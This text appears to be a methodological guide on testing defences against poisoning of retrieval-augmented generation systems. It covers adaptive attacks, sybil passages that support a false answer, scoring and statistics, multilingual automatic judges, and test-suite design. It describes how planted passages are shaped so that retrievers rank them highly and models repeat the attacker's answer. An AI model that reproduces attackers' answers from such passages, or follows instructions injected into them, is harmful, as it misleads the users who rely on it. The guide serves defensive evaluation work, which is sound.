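Attacks that predate a defence cannot show how well it will work once attackers respond to it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence being tested. Adaptive attacks matter because operators often use published methods, which attackers can also read about. Thornton's redesigned attack on hybrid retrieval, for instance, succeeded where the original had failed, though it was tested on a smaller corpus.

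AdvRAGgen is new and fairly strong, but it is not adaptive in this sense because its training accounts for the retriever but not for RAGPart or RAGMask. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack on RAGPart would be difficult and that further checks could detect it. They may be right, but they report no experiment testing this.

The evidence is a little better for the other two defences. Kim and colleagues tried four variants of their attack designed to evade RAGDefender, and these succeeded 8% to 15% of the time. The same variants succeeded 73% to 80% of the time against RobustRAG, although they weren't designed to evade it. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* tests one attacker who can see the genuine retrieved passages and another who can revise a document after seeing SDAG's answer. SDAG did better than normal attention against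 both. In all three papers, the people who designed the defence also designed the attacks on it, so they had little incentive to keep trying once an attack failed.

Adapting to a defence usually costs the attacker something, because text that avoids a filter may rank lower or persuade the model less. Suppose the town gets these results:

| Attack | Success, filter off | Success, filter on |
|---|---|---|
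| Existing attack | 60% | 10% |
| Adaptive attack | 45% | 35% |

The adaptive attack is weaker against an undefended system, but the town should plan for the 35% result. The filter still lowers the attacker's best result from 60% to 35%. Reporting only the first row would make the filter look far better than it is.

Before an adaptive test begins, the tester should write down what the attacker knows (the method, its thresholds, the retriever), how many passages the attacker may plant and how much computing time the attacker has. The attacker should develop the attack on one set of queries and run it on another. Ideally, a separate team acts as the attacker and gets as much time as the designers spent tuning the defence. If that team fails, the tester should report how much effort it made, because a failed attempt over two days is much weaker evidence of robustness than one over two months.

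## Scoring the results and stating their uncertainty

An attack success rate of 80% of queries can mean quite different things depending on how a paper defines success. Zhong and colleagues counted a success if any planted passage reached the top 20 results, and no language model read those results. Sung and colleagues used the top ten. Zhang and colleagues gave a model five passages and had GPT-4o-mini decide whether the model's answer matched the attacker's. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, gave the model ten passages and required an exact match with the attacker's answer.

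Suppose that an attack is tested on ten queries, and the highest-ranked poisoned passage for each comes 1st, 2nd, 4th, 7th, 9th, 12th, 15th, 18th, 30th and 45th. The same attack then has a retrieval attack success rate of 80% for the top 20, 50% for the top ten and 30% for the top five. If the model receives five passages and repeats the false claim in two of the three cases where a poisoned passage is among them, the answer attack success rate is 20%.

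In one test, Zhong and colleagues planted ten passages that each opened with a conspiracy slogan, and at least one ranked in the top 20 for 59.6% of Natural Questions queries. They infer that users would see the slogan after two or three queries. That is reasonable for someone who reads 20 search results, but a RAG system that uses only the top five might never pass the slogan to the model.

An attack whose poisoned passages are retrieved more reliably doesn't always change more answers. In Zhang and colleagues' results for Natural Questions, CorruptRAG-AS, a variant of CorruptRAG-AK, has a lower retrieval F1 than the version of PoisonedRAG that has no access to the retriever (0.86 against 0.96) but succeeds on more queries (89% against 62%). Neither measure can be calculated from the other, but readers can calculate both if a paper publishes the rank of every poisoned passage and the text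 of every answer.

### A form that keeps the results apart

A useful results table has one row for each run and separate columns for retrieval and answers. The ten queries from the town's first filter test fill it in like this:

| Run | Poison in top k | Correct | Attacker's answer | Abstention | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, filter off | – | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, filter on | – | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
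| Poisoned, filter off | 8 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Poisoned, filter on | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The report should also state k, the number of planted passages per query, their share of the corpus, and how the evaluator matched answers.

The last four columns use the categories that Lee and Kim call gold, hijack, abstention and drift. Each answer belongs to exactly one category, so the four columns add up to the number of queries. Abstentions and other errors need separate columns because they do different harm. "I don't know" may lead a resident to phone the pool, while an invented opening time may send them to a locked door. If the attacker wants refusals, an abstention is the answer the attacker wanted, and the evaluator has to compare the number of abstentions with the number in the clean run.

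Zhang and colleagues report accuracy and attack success but not other outcomes. For PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, 27% of answers were correct and 62% were the attacker's. Lee and Kim treat such figures as equivalent to their four categories, but readers can't tell how much of the remaining 11% was abstention.

Some answers mention both claims, such as "A forum post says the pool is closed, but the council says it opens at 8 a.m." Lee and Kim's program flags these answers and classifies each by the claim that comes first, so it would count this one as a successful attack. That rule may be adequate for answers of a few words, but someone has to read longer answers to determine their conclusions.

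Because the town ran the same queries on the clean and poisoned corpora, it can also build a transition matrix, which shows what happened to each clean answer. This is the matrix with the filter on:

| Clean answer | Still correct or now correct | Attacker's answer | Abstention | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (6) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstention (3) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Other error (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

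The attack succeeded twice, but it replaced a correct answer only once. In the other case, the filter had already made the system decline the query. A language model's answers can also vary between identical runs, so it helps to run the system on the clean corpus twice and count the outcomes that change without an attack.

### Six passages that support the same false answer

In a sybil attack, a single attacker poses as several independent sources. Lee and Kim's benchmark, released in July 2026, has 2,982 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, each with six planted passages that support the same false answer in different words. Five language models answered the questions using a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

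Each question has a clean run, an ordinary attack run and a forced-exposure run. Forced exposure bypasses the retriever and always gives the model ten passages, of which six are planted, two support the correct answer and two are filler. It measures how a model handles conflicting evidence when retrieval doesn't affect which passages it sees. In the ordinary attack, only about four planted passages reached the top ten on average.

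The table gives the results with a dense retriever and a reranker.

| Model | Clean: correct | Attack: correct | Attack: attacker's answer | Forced: correct | Forced: attacker's answer | Forced: abstention | Forced: other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.7% | 34.9% | 17.6% | 18.9% | 21.2% | 36.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.4% | 32.0% | 15.8% | 14.6% | 17.4% | 48.7% | 19.4% |
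| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.9% | 32.8% | 15.1% | 18.4% | 21.0% | 19.5% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.9% | 27.3% | 21.7% | 13.9% | 22.2% | 42.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.6% | 21.4% | 14.6% | 12.3% | 16.1% | 48.3% | 23.3% |

Moving from the ordinary attack to forced exposure raises the attack success rate by at most 6 percentage points but lowers the share of correct answers by 9 to 17 points. Reporting only the attack success rate would therefore leave out most of the damage.

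Lee and Kim emphasise that Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B gave the attacker's answer almost equally often but differed by about 17 points on both abstentions and other errors. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because GPT-OSS-120B ran out of space before finishing its answer on 14% to 23% of these questions, and the scoring program counted unfinished answers as other errors. That alone could account for the gap. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B, which had no comparable problem, also have similar attack rates but differ by seven points on abstentions. This smaller difference still supports the point that models with similar attack rates can differ in how often they abstain.

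Another headline figure, the share of answers that were abstentions or other errors, needs a baseline without the attack. Under the ordinary attack, this share was 47% to 66%, and Lee and Kim stress that accuracy and attack success don't distinguish abstentions from other errors. But for every model and retriever, the share was slightly higher without the attack. Most of it reflects hard questions and strict scoring, with little sign of harm from the poisoning.

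The transition results are more informative because they start from questions the model answered correctly on the clean corpus. Each row shows what happened to those answers under forced exposure.

| Model | Still correct | Attacker's answer | Abstention | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.4% | 26.2% | 31.4% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.5% | 21.0% | 46.4% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.1% | 26.6% | 17.3% | 27.1% |
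| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9% | 26.9% | 39.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.7% | 22.0% | 41.0% | 15.3% |

Llama-3.1-70B lost more correct answers than Qwen2.5-72B, but it declined to answer much more often and gave the attacker's answer less often. A hospital might prefer that trade-off, but a service whose users have nowhere else to ask might not.

This table covers only the first row of a full matrix, so it can't show what happened to questions the models declined on the clean corpus. Under the ordinary attack, GPT-4o-mini's abstentions fell from 33.0% to 21.5%, probably because the planted passages supplied an answer where it had found none.

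The best argument for recording all four outcomes comes from a smaller test on 500 questions with Qwen2.5-72B. In this test, Lee and Kim compared the varied passages with six near-identical copies, again under forced exposure.

| Planted passages | Correct | Attacker's answer | Abstention | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six near-identical copies | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Six differently worded passages | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |

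The copies look almost harmless when measured only by attack success, but they leave fewer correct answers than the varied passages do. A filter for overlapping words caught every group of copies but none of the varied groups. A filter based on vectors caught 86% of the varied groups and wrongly flagged 1.8% of genuine passage pairs on the same topic. With a looser threshold, it caught 99% but wrongly flagged 12%.

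The attack success rates depend on the ratio of planted to correct passages, the question set and the quality of the planted text. The ratio was fixed at six planted passages to two correct ones. Under forced exposure, the average success rate ranged from 18% on one set of multi-step questions to 28% on the trivia set TriviaQA. In a check of 100 groups of planted passages, 76 met the researchers' strict standard for supporting the false answer, and attacks from those groups succeeded 3.6 percentage points more often than average.

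### Three measures of retrieval robustness

Transition matrices show the effect of an attack. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar question-by-question approach to measure the effect of ordinary retrieval, and deliberately excludes attacks. Its benchmark has 1,500 questions, 500 each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ASQA. Each model answers without retrieval, then with 5 to 100 Wikipedia passages in three different orders.

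Let f(q, k, o) be 1 if the model answers query q correctly with k passages in order o, and 0 otherwise. The closed-book result is f(q, 0). The three measures are:

No-degradation rate = share of runs in which f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0)

Retrieval size robustness = share of runs above the smallest k in which f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, j, o) for every smaller j tested

Retrieval order robustness = average over q and k of 1 − 2 × the standard deviation of f(q, k, o) across orders

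Suppose a model knows without retrieval which river runs through the town. With five passages, it answers correctly in all three orders. With ten, it answers incorrectly in one order. The no-degradation rate is 5/6, or 83%, because one of the six runs did worse than the model alone. Size robustness is 2/3, or 67%. Order robustness is 1 for five passages and 0.06 for ten, which averages 0.53.

All 11 models that Cao and colleagues tested scored above 80% on each measure, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. This suggests that ordinary retrieval rarely makes a model's answers worse. But Mistral Large lost the right answer on about 14% of the questions when it used retrieved passages, and keeping those answers would have raised its accuracy by about 12 points. Some larger models had lower no-degradation rates than smaller ones because they knew more answers without retrieval and so had more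 right answers to lose. Showing a model its own closed-book answer alongside the passages improved robustness but seemed to limit its gains from retrieval.

A system that answers every question wrongly, with and without retrieval, scores 100% on all three measures, so these measures are useful only alongside accuracy. A high score also doesn't show that a system resists planted text. An evaluator could calculate the no-degradation rate on a poisoned corpus to see how often retrieval still does no worse than the model's memory, which is a good way to decide whether to switch retrieval off during an attack.

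### How many queries are enough

A success rate from a test is an estimate of the rate on all similar queries. For a rate p measured on n queries, the 95% Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. The more familiar interval, p plus or minus a margin, fails when a good defence keeps the attack's success rate near zero. With no successes in 50 queries, it gives a range of 0% to 0%, even though 50 queries can't prove that an attack never works.

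| Successes | Queries | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| 5 | 100 | 5% | 2% to 11% |
| 25 | 500 | 5% | 3% to 7% |
| 50 | 100 | 50% | 40% to 60% |

A defence that lets through 5 attacks in 100 may therefore be no better than one that lets through 10.

To plan a comparison, the evaluator needs to choose the smallest difference worth detecting. For two independent groups of queries with true success rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is roughly

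n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A test needs about 140 queries per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 5% and 15% at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 430 per group to have the same chance of detecting the difference between 5% and 10%. With 100 queries per group, a common size in this literature, a test would often miss the first difference and usually miss the second.

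### Paired tests and shared documents

These sample sizes assume that each defence faces different queries. Evaluators normally run both defences on the same queries, which calls for a paired test. Suppose attacks succeed on 12 of 100 queries with filter A and 5 with filter B, including 4 that succeed with both. That leaves 8 that succeed only with A and 1 only with B. McNemar's test uses only these nine queries. If the filters were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. A test that ignored the pairing would give about 8%, and the town might wrongly conclude that it had found no evidence of a difference.

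Queries also may not be independent of one another. If five questions all depend on the council timetable, one false notice could change all five answers. Twenty documents with five questions each give 100 queries but much less information than 100 unrelated ones. The loss depends on ρ, the correlation between outcomes for questions about the same document. With m questions per document, the effective number of queries is

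n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 100 queries give about as much information as 33 independent ones. An attack success rate of 20% then has an interval of roughly 10% to 36%, compared with 13% to 29% if all 100 queries were independent.

An evaluator who doesn't know ρ can resample by document, using a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw 20 documents at random from the 20, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the queries for each document drawn and calculate the success rate.
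3. Repeat several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The same method works for any group of items that share a cause. Translations of the same question should stay together, as should attacks built from the same scenario and, in Li, Fan and Zhuang's privacy audit, queries for the same document. But the method needs a reasonable number of groups. Thornton's 25 attacks came from five scenarios, which can't represent all other scenarios even with resampling.

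### Averages that hide a failure

Suppose that under one defence, an attack succeeds on 4% of queries in seven languages and 40% in the eighth. The mean is (7 × 4 + 40) / 8, or 8.5%, which is not the success rate in any of the languages. Another defence might let the attack succeed on 10% of queries in every language.

| Score | Defence A: 4% in seven languages, 40% in one | Defence B: 10% in all eight |
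|---|---|---|
| Mean across languages | 8.5% | 10% |
| Worst language | 40% | 10% |
| Weighted, if 2% of queries are in the weak language | 4.7% | 10% |
| Weighted, if 30% are | 14.8% | 10% |

Defence A has the better mean, but B is better for speakers of the weak language. A deployment-weighted score multiplies each language's rate by its share of real queries and adds the results. A has the better weighted score when fewer than one query in six is in the weak language.

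The deployment-weighted score estimates total harm if attacks have the same distribution across languages as ordinary queries. An attacker who knows which language is weakest can concentrate on it, so the worst-language score is a better guide to a deliberate attack. It also reveals poor results for a small group of users that the average could hide. For most systems, the report should give both scores and the result for every language.

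However, the worst score tends to look worse than the true rate for that language. If the true success rate is 5% in all eight languages and each test has 50 queries, there is a 58% chance that at least one language will show 10% or more. The evaluator can retest the worst language on new queries or use wider intervals that allow for eight comparisons. Lee and Kim made a similar correction when they compared retrievers in 15 tests, requiring a significance level of 0.0033 in each.

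The same applies to domains. A test with eight languages and five domains has 40 combinations, and 50 queries in each would give a precise overall mean but only a rough figure for any one combination.

### Automatic judges in several languages

A program can sort very short answers by matching text, though not perfectly. A researcher on the sybil benchmark read 250 clean answers that its program had classed as other errors and found the correct answer in about 15% of them. Longer answers, or answers in several languages, usually need a person or a language model to judge them.

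Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models as judges in 25 languages. Each model judged equivalent answers in different languages, so its verdict should not have changed. Average agreement between languages was only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts. All versions of kappa have the form

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

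A judge can have high accuracy and a low kappa across languages. On one question-answering set, GPT-3.5 judged 97.7% of answers correctly with a kappa of 0.14. Since nearly every verdict was "correct", its verdicts in any two languages would agree about 95% of the time by chance, and a rough calculation puts their actual agreement at 96%. Some other judges did have a serious problem. For example, Llama-3.3 accepted only 79% of the correct answers in the same set.

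The study used only reference answers, which were all meant to be correct, so its results can't measure how often a judge accepts a false answer. That may be the more important error in a poisoning test. A majority vote of three open models was usually more consistent across languages than the worst of the three. But on yes-or-no verdicts, it beat the best of them on only two of the five datasets, so it mainly protects against an unlucky choice of judge.

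These judges are now old, but *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that eight automatic evaluators still gave identical content different scores depending on its language. Among the judges that rated answers from 1 to 5, Hindi and Hebrew received the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. If a poisoning test counted every answer rated 4 or above as correct, a system could appear more robust in Hindi than in Spanish even if it behaved the same in both.

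Judges that choose between two answers have another bias. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) finds that most prefer an English answer to one in another language, whichever is correct. In the pool example, such a judge might prefer "closed" to "a las ocho de la mañana". The judge can avoid that comparison by classifying each answer separately, with the correct and false claims written in the answer's language.

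Researchers often skip human checks of LLM judges in multilingual and low-resource settings, where they are needed most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers on such settings, of which 23 compared a judge with human or reference labels in at least one language. One of those 23 used its judge in five languages but checked it only in English. Eight of the 33 papers reported no check, including *MIRAGE-Bench*, which used a judge in 18 languages.

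#### Checking a judge with human labels

*MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful example of how to collect the labels. Native speakers assessed RAG answers to 250 MIRACL questions in each of five languages, using a flow chart to label each sentence. The English work took about 25 hours, or five and a half minutes per question. Agreement on whether the retrieved passages supported a sentence was high, with a kappa of 0.70 to 0.88, though only ten answers per language had three annotators.

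Their main label, faithfulness, would be misleading in a poisoning test because an answer is faithful if the retrieved passages support it, even if those passages are false. If the model accurately repeats a false closing notice that an attacker planted, a faithfulness judge should rate the answer fully faithful. Annotators therefore need to compare answers with both a trusted source and the attacker's target answer.

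The number of labels matters in each language as well as overall. In *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (2026), annotators confirmed a judge's verdict in 104 of 117 cases across seven languages (88.9%, with a Wilson interval of 82% to 93%). The average of 17 cases per language is too few to check the judge in any one language, since even 15 confirmations out of 17 would leave an interval of 66% to 97%. The annotators also saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, which probably made them more likely to agree.

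An evaluator can check a judge as follows:

1. Write a few dozen test answers in every language, covering all four outcomes, and include some that quote the false claim only to reject it. The right labels are then known in advance. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses a related method, deliberately damaging good answers so that the better one of each pair is known without human labels.
2. Drop or replace any judge that fails these easy cases in a language.
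3. Sample real answers from each language and from each outcome the judge assigned. A purely random sample of 100 would contain only about five of the attacker's answers if the attack succeeds 5% of the time.
4. Have at least two speakers of the language label them without seeing the judge's verdict or which defence was on.
5. Calculate the judge's error rates separately for each language, weighting the sampled answers so that each outcome counts in proportion to its share of the full results.

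Overall agreement is a poor summary of the labels. When Lee and Kim used a language model to explain why clean answers had counted as other errors, it agreed with a human on 82.8% of them. But most answers belonged to one category, so chance agreement was 76.7% and kappa was only 0.26. The model estimated that 3% of the errors were correct answers that the program had missed, while the human estimated 15%.

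Error rates for each language also allow a correction. Let s be the share of the attacker's answers that the judge recognises, and e the share of other answers that it wrongly labels as the attacker's. Then:

corrected rate = (observed rate − e) / (s − e)

Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of queries in both English and Polish. The judge recognises 95% of the attacker's answers in English but only 70% in Polish (s), and in both languages it mistakes 2% of other answers for the attacker's (e). It will report success rates of 20.6% in English and 15.6% in Polish, so the defence will seem to work better in Polish. Correcting for s and e returns both rates to 20%. Because s and e are estimated from a human-labelled sample, the interval should include the uncertainty from that sample as well as from the queries. If s is close to e in a language, the judge can barely distinguish the attacker's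 answers from others, and people will have to label the answers instead.

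## Assembling, sizing and maintaining the test suite

Replacing one language model with another can change an attack's success rate by 17 percentage points, which is more than some defences reduce it. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, found this by running one attack on 432 versions of a RAG pipeline. Anyone assembling a test suite therefore has to choose pipeline settings as carefully as domains and languages.

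### Pipeline settings that change the results

The study is a full factorial experiment, covering every combination of two question sets, three retrievers, three values of k (2, 3 and 5), two passage lengths, two amounts of overlap between neighbouring passages, two language models and three database arrangements. The arrangements are one poisoned database, a poisoned database alongside a clean copy, and two poisoned copies. There are 100 pairs of similar questions, each with one question from HotpotQA and one from MS MARCO.

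Pereira and colleagues then fitted a linear regression, which estimates the average effect of changing one setting while the others stay the same. The table gives these effects in percentage points. The paper lists only the five largest for each outcome, and a dash marks the rest.

| Change | Poison in top k | Attacker's answer | Correct answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 to a dense retriever | −4 | −7 | +10 | −3 |
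| BM25 to a graph-based retriever | −17 | −14 | +7 | +8 |
| HotpotQA to MS MARCO | −10 | – | – | – |
| k from 2 to 5 | +9 | – | – | −5 |
| Llama 4 Scout to GPT-OSS-120B | – | +17 | −9 | −8 |
| Adding a clean second database | – | −4 | +6 | – |
| Poisoning both databases instead of one | – | +6 | −7 | – |

Results differed greatly between the question sets that these averages combine. The graph-based retriever, which follows links between related documents, exposed far fewer MS MARCO queries to poison than BM25 did. On HotpotQA, exposure was high with all three retrievers and nearly total at the larger values of k. Among the combinations of settings that Pereira and colleagues examined, question set and retriever had the strongest joint effect on attack success, followed by question set, retriever and k together.

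The ranking of retrievers also depends on the attack. Each planted passage opens with the user's question and the false answer, so it shares many words with the query and BM25 tends to rank it highly. By contrast, the unnatural text that Zhong and colleagues aimed at Contriever worked against that dense retriever but not against BM25.

All 432 configurations use the same 100 pairs of questions, so the study is smaller than the number of configurations suggests. The benefit of adding a second database is also hard to interpret, because the second is a copy of the first. Adding it doubles the number of genuine passages, and the higher evidence density may explain the improvement.

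Passage length hardly mattered, but the study compared only passages of 512 and 768 tokens. A planted paragraph probably fits within either length, so the software would seldom have split one. Nie and colleagues tested much shorter passages, of 128 to 512 characters, and added a reranker. The table shows their answer attack success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o.

| Attack | Retriever only | With splitting and reranking |
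|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the retriever | 88% | 13% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90% | 15% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% | 32% |
| An attack designed for the whole pipeline | 93% | 92% |

All four attacks would look about equally dangerous if tested on whole documents with only a retriever. In the full pipeline, which adds document splitting and reranking, three of them mostly fail. The fourth, designed for that pipeline, still succeeds on 92% of queries, so a tester who tried only the other three might wrongly conclude that splitting and reranking solve the problem. The comparison changes splitting and reranking together, so it can't show which of them weakened the three older attacks more.

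A reranker can also make clean retrieval worse. *FreshStack* (Thakur, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested one on the combined results of four retrievers for five programming topics. The reranker improved the ranking for three topics and worsened it for two. For the web framework Laravel, the score fell from 0.426 to 0.319 on a version of nDCG that penalises repeated information.

A sensible starting point is the configuration the operator runs. The tester can then change k, the reranker and the language model one at a time in a few cells.

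### The full design and its cost

Suppose a team wants to cover six domains, eight languages, four classes of attack and three retrievers, with and without one defence. The clean runs need no attack, so the numbers of conditions are:

Poisoned: 6 × 8 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,152

Clean: 6 × 8 × 3 × 2 = 288

Running 100 queries in each of the 1,440 conditions requires 144,000 answers. At two seconds per answer, one copy of the model would take 80 hours, which would be feasible for many teams.

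Preparation takes more work. Six domains in eight languages need 4,800 queries. If a speaker of the relevant language spends five minutes checking each query and its target answer, the checking takes 400 hours, not including the time to write poisoned passages.

The design also omits many test conditions. Testing three values of k, each with and without a reranker, would raise the total to 864,000 answers. The eight languages cover only cases where the query and the poison share a language, and each mixed-language setting would add as many answers as another language. Even with these additions, 100 queries per cell would give only a rough success rate.

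### A core set and a sample

The team can avoid most of this work by running every combination of attack and retriever for only a few domains and languages and sampling the rest. In this example, two domains and three languages get the full set of tests, which makes six pairs. For each of the other 42 pairs, the team runs one attack with one retriever, on 50 queries instead of 100.

| Part | Domain and language pairs | Poisoned conditions | Clean conditions | Queries per condition | Answers |
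|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 48 | 1,152 | 288 | 100 | 144,000 |
| Core | 6 | 144 | 36 | 100 | 18,000 |
| Sample | 42 | 84 | 84 | 50 | 8,400 |
| Core and sample | 48 | 228 | 120 | 100 or 50 | 26,400 |

The reduced design needs 18% as many answers as the full design, and 2,700 queries instead of 4,800. If the team rotates the attacks and retrievers from one pair to the next, it still tests every attack at least once with each domain, language and retriever, and every retriever with each domain and language.

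In software, pairwise testing means testing every pair of conditions. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, says that one or two factors cause most software failures. But it warns that testing all pairs is not enough, because many failures appear only when more than two conditions hold.

Suppose a filter fails only on fluent false claims about medicine in Swahili. The sample tests Swahili medical queries with one of the four attacks, so it has a three-in-four chance of missing the failure. If the failure also occurs only with a particular retriever, the chance rises to 11 in 12.

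Failures like this are plausible. On Thornton's security forum, for example, success depended on the combination of attack and retriever, and perhaps on corpus size. The reduced design can't examine the strongest three-way effect in the factorial study, because that effect involves k, which the design keeps fixed.

A reduced design can also credit an effect to the wrong setting. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives the example of a floor-wax experiment with five ingredients, each at two levels. All the combinations would take 32 runs, but the experimenters used only eight. They could then no longer separate the effect of one ingredient from the joint effects of certain pairs. In a poisoning test, the same problem might look like this, with invented figures:

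| Language | Retriever | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | BM25 | Text repeating the query | 60% |
| English | Dense | Fluent false claim | 20% |
| Polish | BM25 | Fluent false claim | 20% |
| Polish | Dense | Text repeating the query | 60% |

Text that repeats the query seems three times as successful as a fluent claim. This could be because it is a stronger attack, or because both attacks are equally strong and the system is weak only with BM25 in English and the dense retriever in Polish. Four more runs with the attacks swapped would show which explanation is correct.

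*Fractional Factorial Designs for Experiments With Factors at Two and Three Levels* (Connor and Young, 1961) provides a set of designs that avoid this confusion by separating all single-factor effects and two-factor interactions from one another. The designs still rely on an assumption about interactions among three or more factors.

The team should reserve part of its budget for following up unexpected results. Running every attack and retriever on one more domain-language pair takes 30 conditions, or 3,000 answers at 100 queries each. Swahili medical queries would be a good choice for this full run if their sampled cell has a much higher attack rate than other Swahili cells and other medical cells.

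### Building the suite in order

An early mistake can later look like a security result, so the team should check the data for problems at each stage.

1. Define the claim before running anything. For the town, it might be that an attacker who adds five forum posts per question gets a chosen false answer to fewer than 10% of questions in English, Spanish and Polish, while clean accuracy falls by no more than two points. A team that settles the claim afterwards can choose the most flattering results. One sign is that k, the list of languages or the definition of success changes from table to table without a reason.
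2. Check clean retrieval in every language. A retriever that can barely find Polish pages will probably miss Polish poison too, and the system will look safe. In the data, clean retrieval and attack success are both low in the same language.
3. Select the queries by a fixed rule, and record how many the rule removes in each cell. A common error is to keep only questions on which a trial attack succeeded. The attack success rate without a defence is then close to 100% in every cell, even where the retriever is poor.
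4. Write the target answers and have a speaker of each language verify them. A supposedly false answer may be true, or may be another name for the correct one. If so, it will turn up in the clean runs, sometimes in only one language because a translation changed its meaning.
5. Insert the poison into a copy of the corpus and split it in the same way as the genuine documents. One long planted document may become three passages, which gives the attacker more chances than the team intended. The results will then contain more poisoned passages for a query than the stated number. If poisoned passages appear in a clean run, the index still holds text from an earlier attack.
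6. Run the controls, including closed-book answers, random deletion, and true notices that match the false ones in length and style. Check that switching the defence off changes nothing else. If it also switches off the reranker, answers will change even for queries from which the defence removed no passages.
7. Audit answers by hand in every language. In the retriever-only test of PoisonedRAG by Nie and colleagues, 33% of answers counted as correct and 88% as the attacker's, which adds up to 121%. If both figures cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the answers counted as both, and someone has to read them to see which claim they support.
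8. Publish the results for every cell, with the number of queries and all four outcomes. Teams sometimes leave failed or unfinished cells out of an average without saying so. The total number of answers will then be smaller than the number of conditions multiplied by the queries in each.

### Renewing the questions

A public benchmark becomes less useful with age. Models memorise its questions, its answers go out of date and, as Thakur, Lin and colleagues point out, developers keep tuning their systems to its leaderboard.

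FreshStack builds new tests largely automatically. It takes questions with accepted answers from Stack Overflow and builds a corpus from the code and documentation of related projects. GPT-4o breaks each accepted answer into key facts. Several retrievers then search the corpus for evidence, sometimes using the answer as well as the question, and GPT-4o marks which passages support which facts. The first release has 672 questions on five topics, asked between January 2023 and June 2024.

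Searching with the answer helps find evidence that the question alone would miss. FreshStack averages 6 to 11 labelled passages per question, depending on the topic, far more than BEIR's version of Natural Questions. The labels need checking, though, because an expert who reviewed 60 passages that GPT-4o had marked as supporting a fact judged 17% of the labels wrong and another 12% only partly right. The review did not cover passages that GPT-4o had rejected.

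Thakur, Lin and colleagues also removed every question with a key fact that no passage supported. A poisoning test should keep some of these questions, just as it should include unanswerable ones.

New questions can lose their value quickly. On FreshStack's computer-vision topic, GPT-4.1 covered 65% of the key facts without any documents and 62% with retrieved ones. Its training data extended to June 2024, when the last FreshStack questions were asked. GPT-4o, with training data only to October 2023, did slightly better with documents (63%) than without (59%). Models released in 2026 were probably trained on much of this material, so testers should test every new model without documents and replace the questions it answers correctly.

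### Keeping versions of the corpus

A test suite can keep its questions and update only the documents. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) tried this with FreshStack's questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models. They rebuilt the corpus as it stood in October 2024 and October 2025, using each project's last saved version before the chosen date. Recording those version numbers lets another team reconstruct the same corpus.

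LangChain's own collection shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628 in that year, yet only one of 640 key facts lost all its support. Other projects had come to cover much of the same material. The ranking of 14 retrieval models by recall in the top 50 also changed little, with a correlation of 0.978, meaning that only one of the 91 pairs of models swapped places. The ranking by coverage of the key facts in the top 20 changed more, with a correlation of 0.692, or 14 swaps.

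This result is less reassuring for a poisoning test. LangChain's own collection held 51% of the supporting documents in 2024 and 25% in 2025. A defence that trusted only this official source would have lost much of its evidence, although almost every question remained answerable. The key facts also come from the original forum answers, so a passage may support advice that no longer works. Kuissi and colleagues tested no attacks.

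When maintainers replace a corpus or question set, they should run one unchanged system on both versions. Suppose attacks succeeded 20% of the time against last year's system on last year's test, and succeed 30% of the time against this year's system on this year's test. If last year's system also has a 30% attack success rate on the new test, the test has become harder and the newer system is no less secure than the old one.

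### Questions whose answers change

In *RADAR* (ICML 2026), Chen, Lyu and colleagues presented a benchmark of 500 questions whose correct answers change over time. For each question and date, they collected the top 50 web pages from a Google search. A DeepSeek model wrote the attack text, which either makes a false claim or gives instructions to the language model. The number of poisoned pages can vary from date to date.

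The proposed defence is also called RADAR. It prompts the model to answer from each page separately, identifies which answers agree or conflict, and keeps a consistent group. It treats its previous answer as extra evidence, which new pages can outweigh.

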